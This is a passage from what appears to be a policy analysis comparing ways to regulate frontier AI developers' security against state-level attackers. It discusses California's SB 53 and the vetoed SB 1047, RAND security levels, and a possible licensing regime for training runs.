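| Standards enforced by government | All developers of high-risk models | High | High | High |
| Approval for sales to federal agencies | Developers who want those sales | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Volunteers | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
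| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody | Low | Low | Low |

Only the first option has protection against states as a goal. Under it, government staff would inspect companies and try to break into their systems, and the regulator could suspend a company's operations. The ratings are the researchers' judgements and don't guarantee that a regulator would succeed. A law also can't make SL5 achievable if it isn't yet.

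The current state laws have the legal force and fines of the first option but lack its main part, because they largely let companies choose their own standard. A company can comply fully with SB 53 by publishing a framework with modest security and following it.

### Permission to train or release

None of these laws requires a developer to withstand attacks by a state, or to reach a particular security level before training or releasing a model. California came close in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill that the governor vetoed. LegiPlex's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* lists duties a developer would have had to meet before training, including a written safety and security protocol. The bill would also have required cybersecurity suited to the risks, including those from sophisticated attackers.

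*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines how a stronger law might develop. Companies would first tell the government how they protect their weights. The requirements would become stricter as models improved, possibly following RAND's security levels, with intelligence agencies helping at SL4 and SL5. The government would halt training runs that broke the rules.

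A law of this kind would remove much of Anthropic's reason for giving up its unconditional promise to pause, because its American rivals would have to pause too. The law wouldn't bind Moonshot or a foreign intelligence service, so it would have to require a level of security that developers could reach without pausing for years. Under METR's template, a company would need SL3 before developing a model in several of the template's danger tiers, and a legislature could start with that requirement. The outside reviews reported in December suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic would have to improve their security to meet even that.
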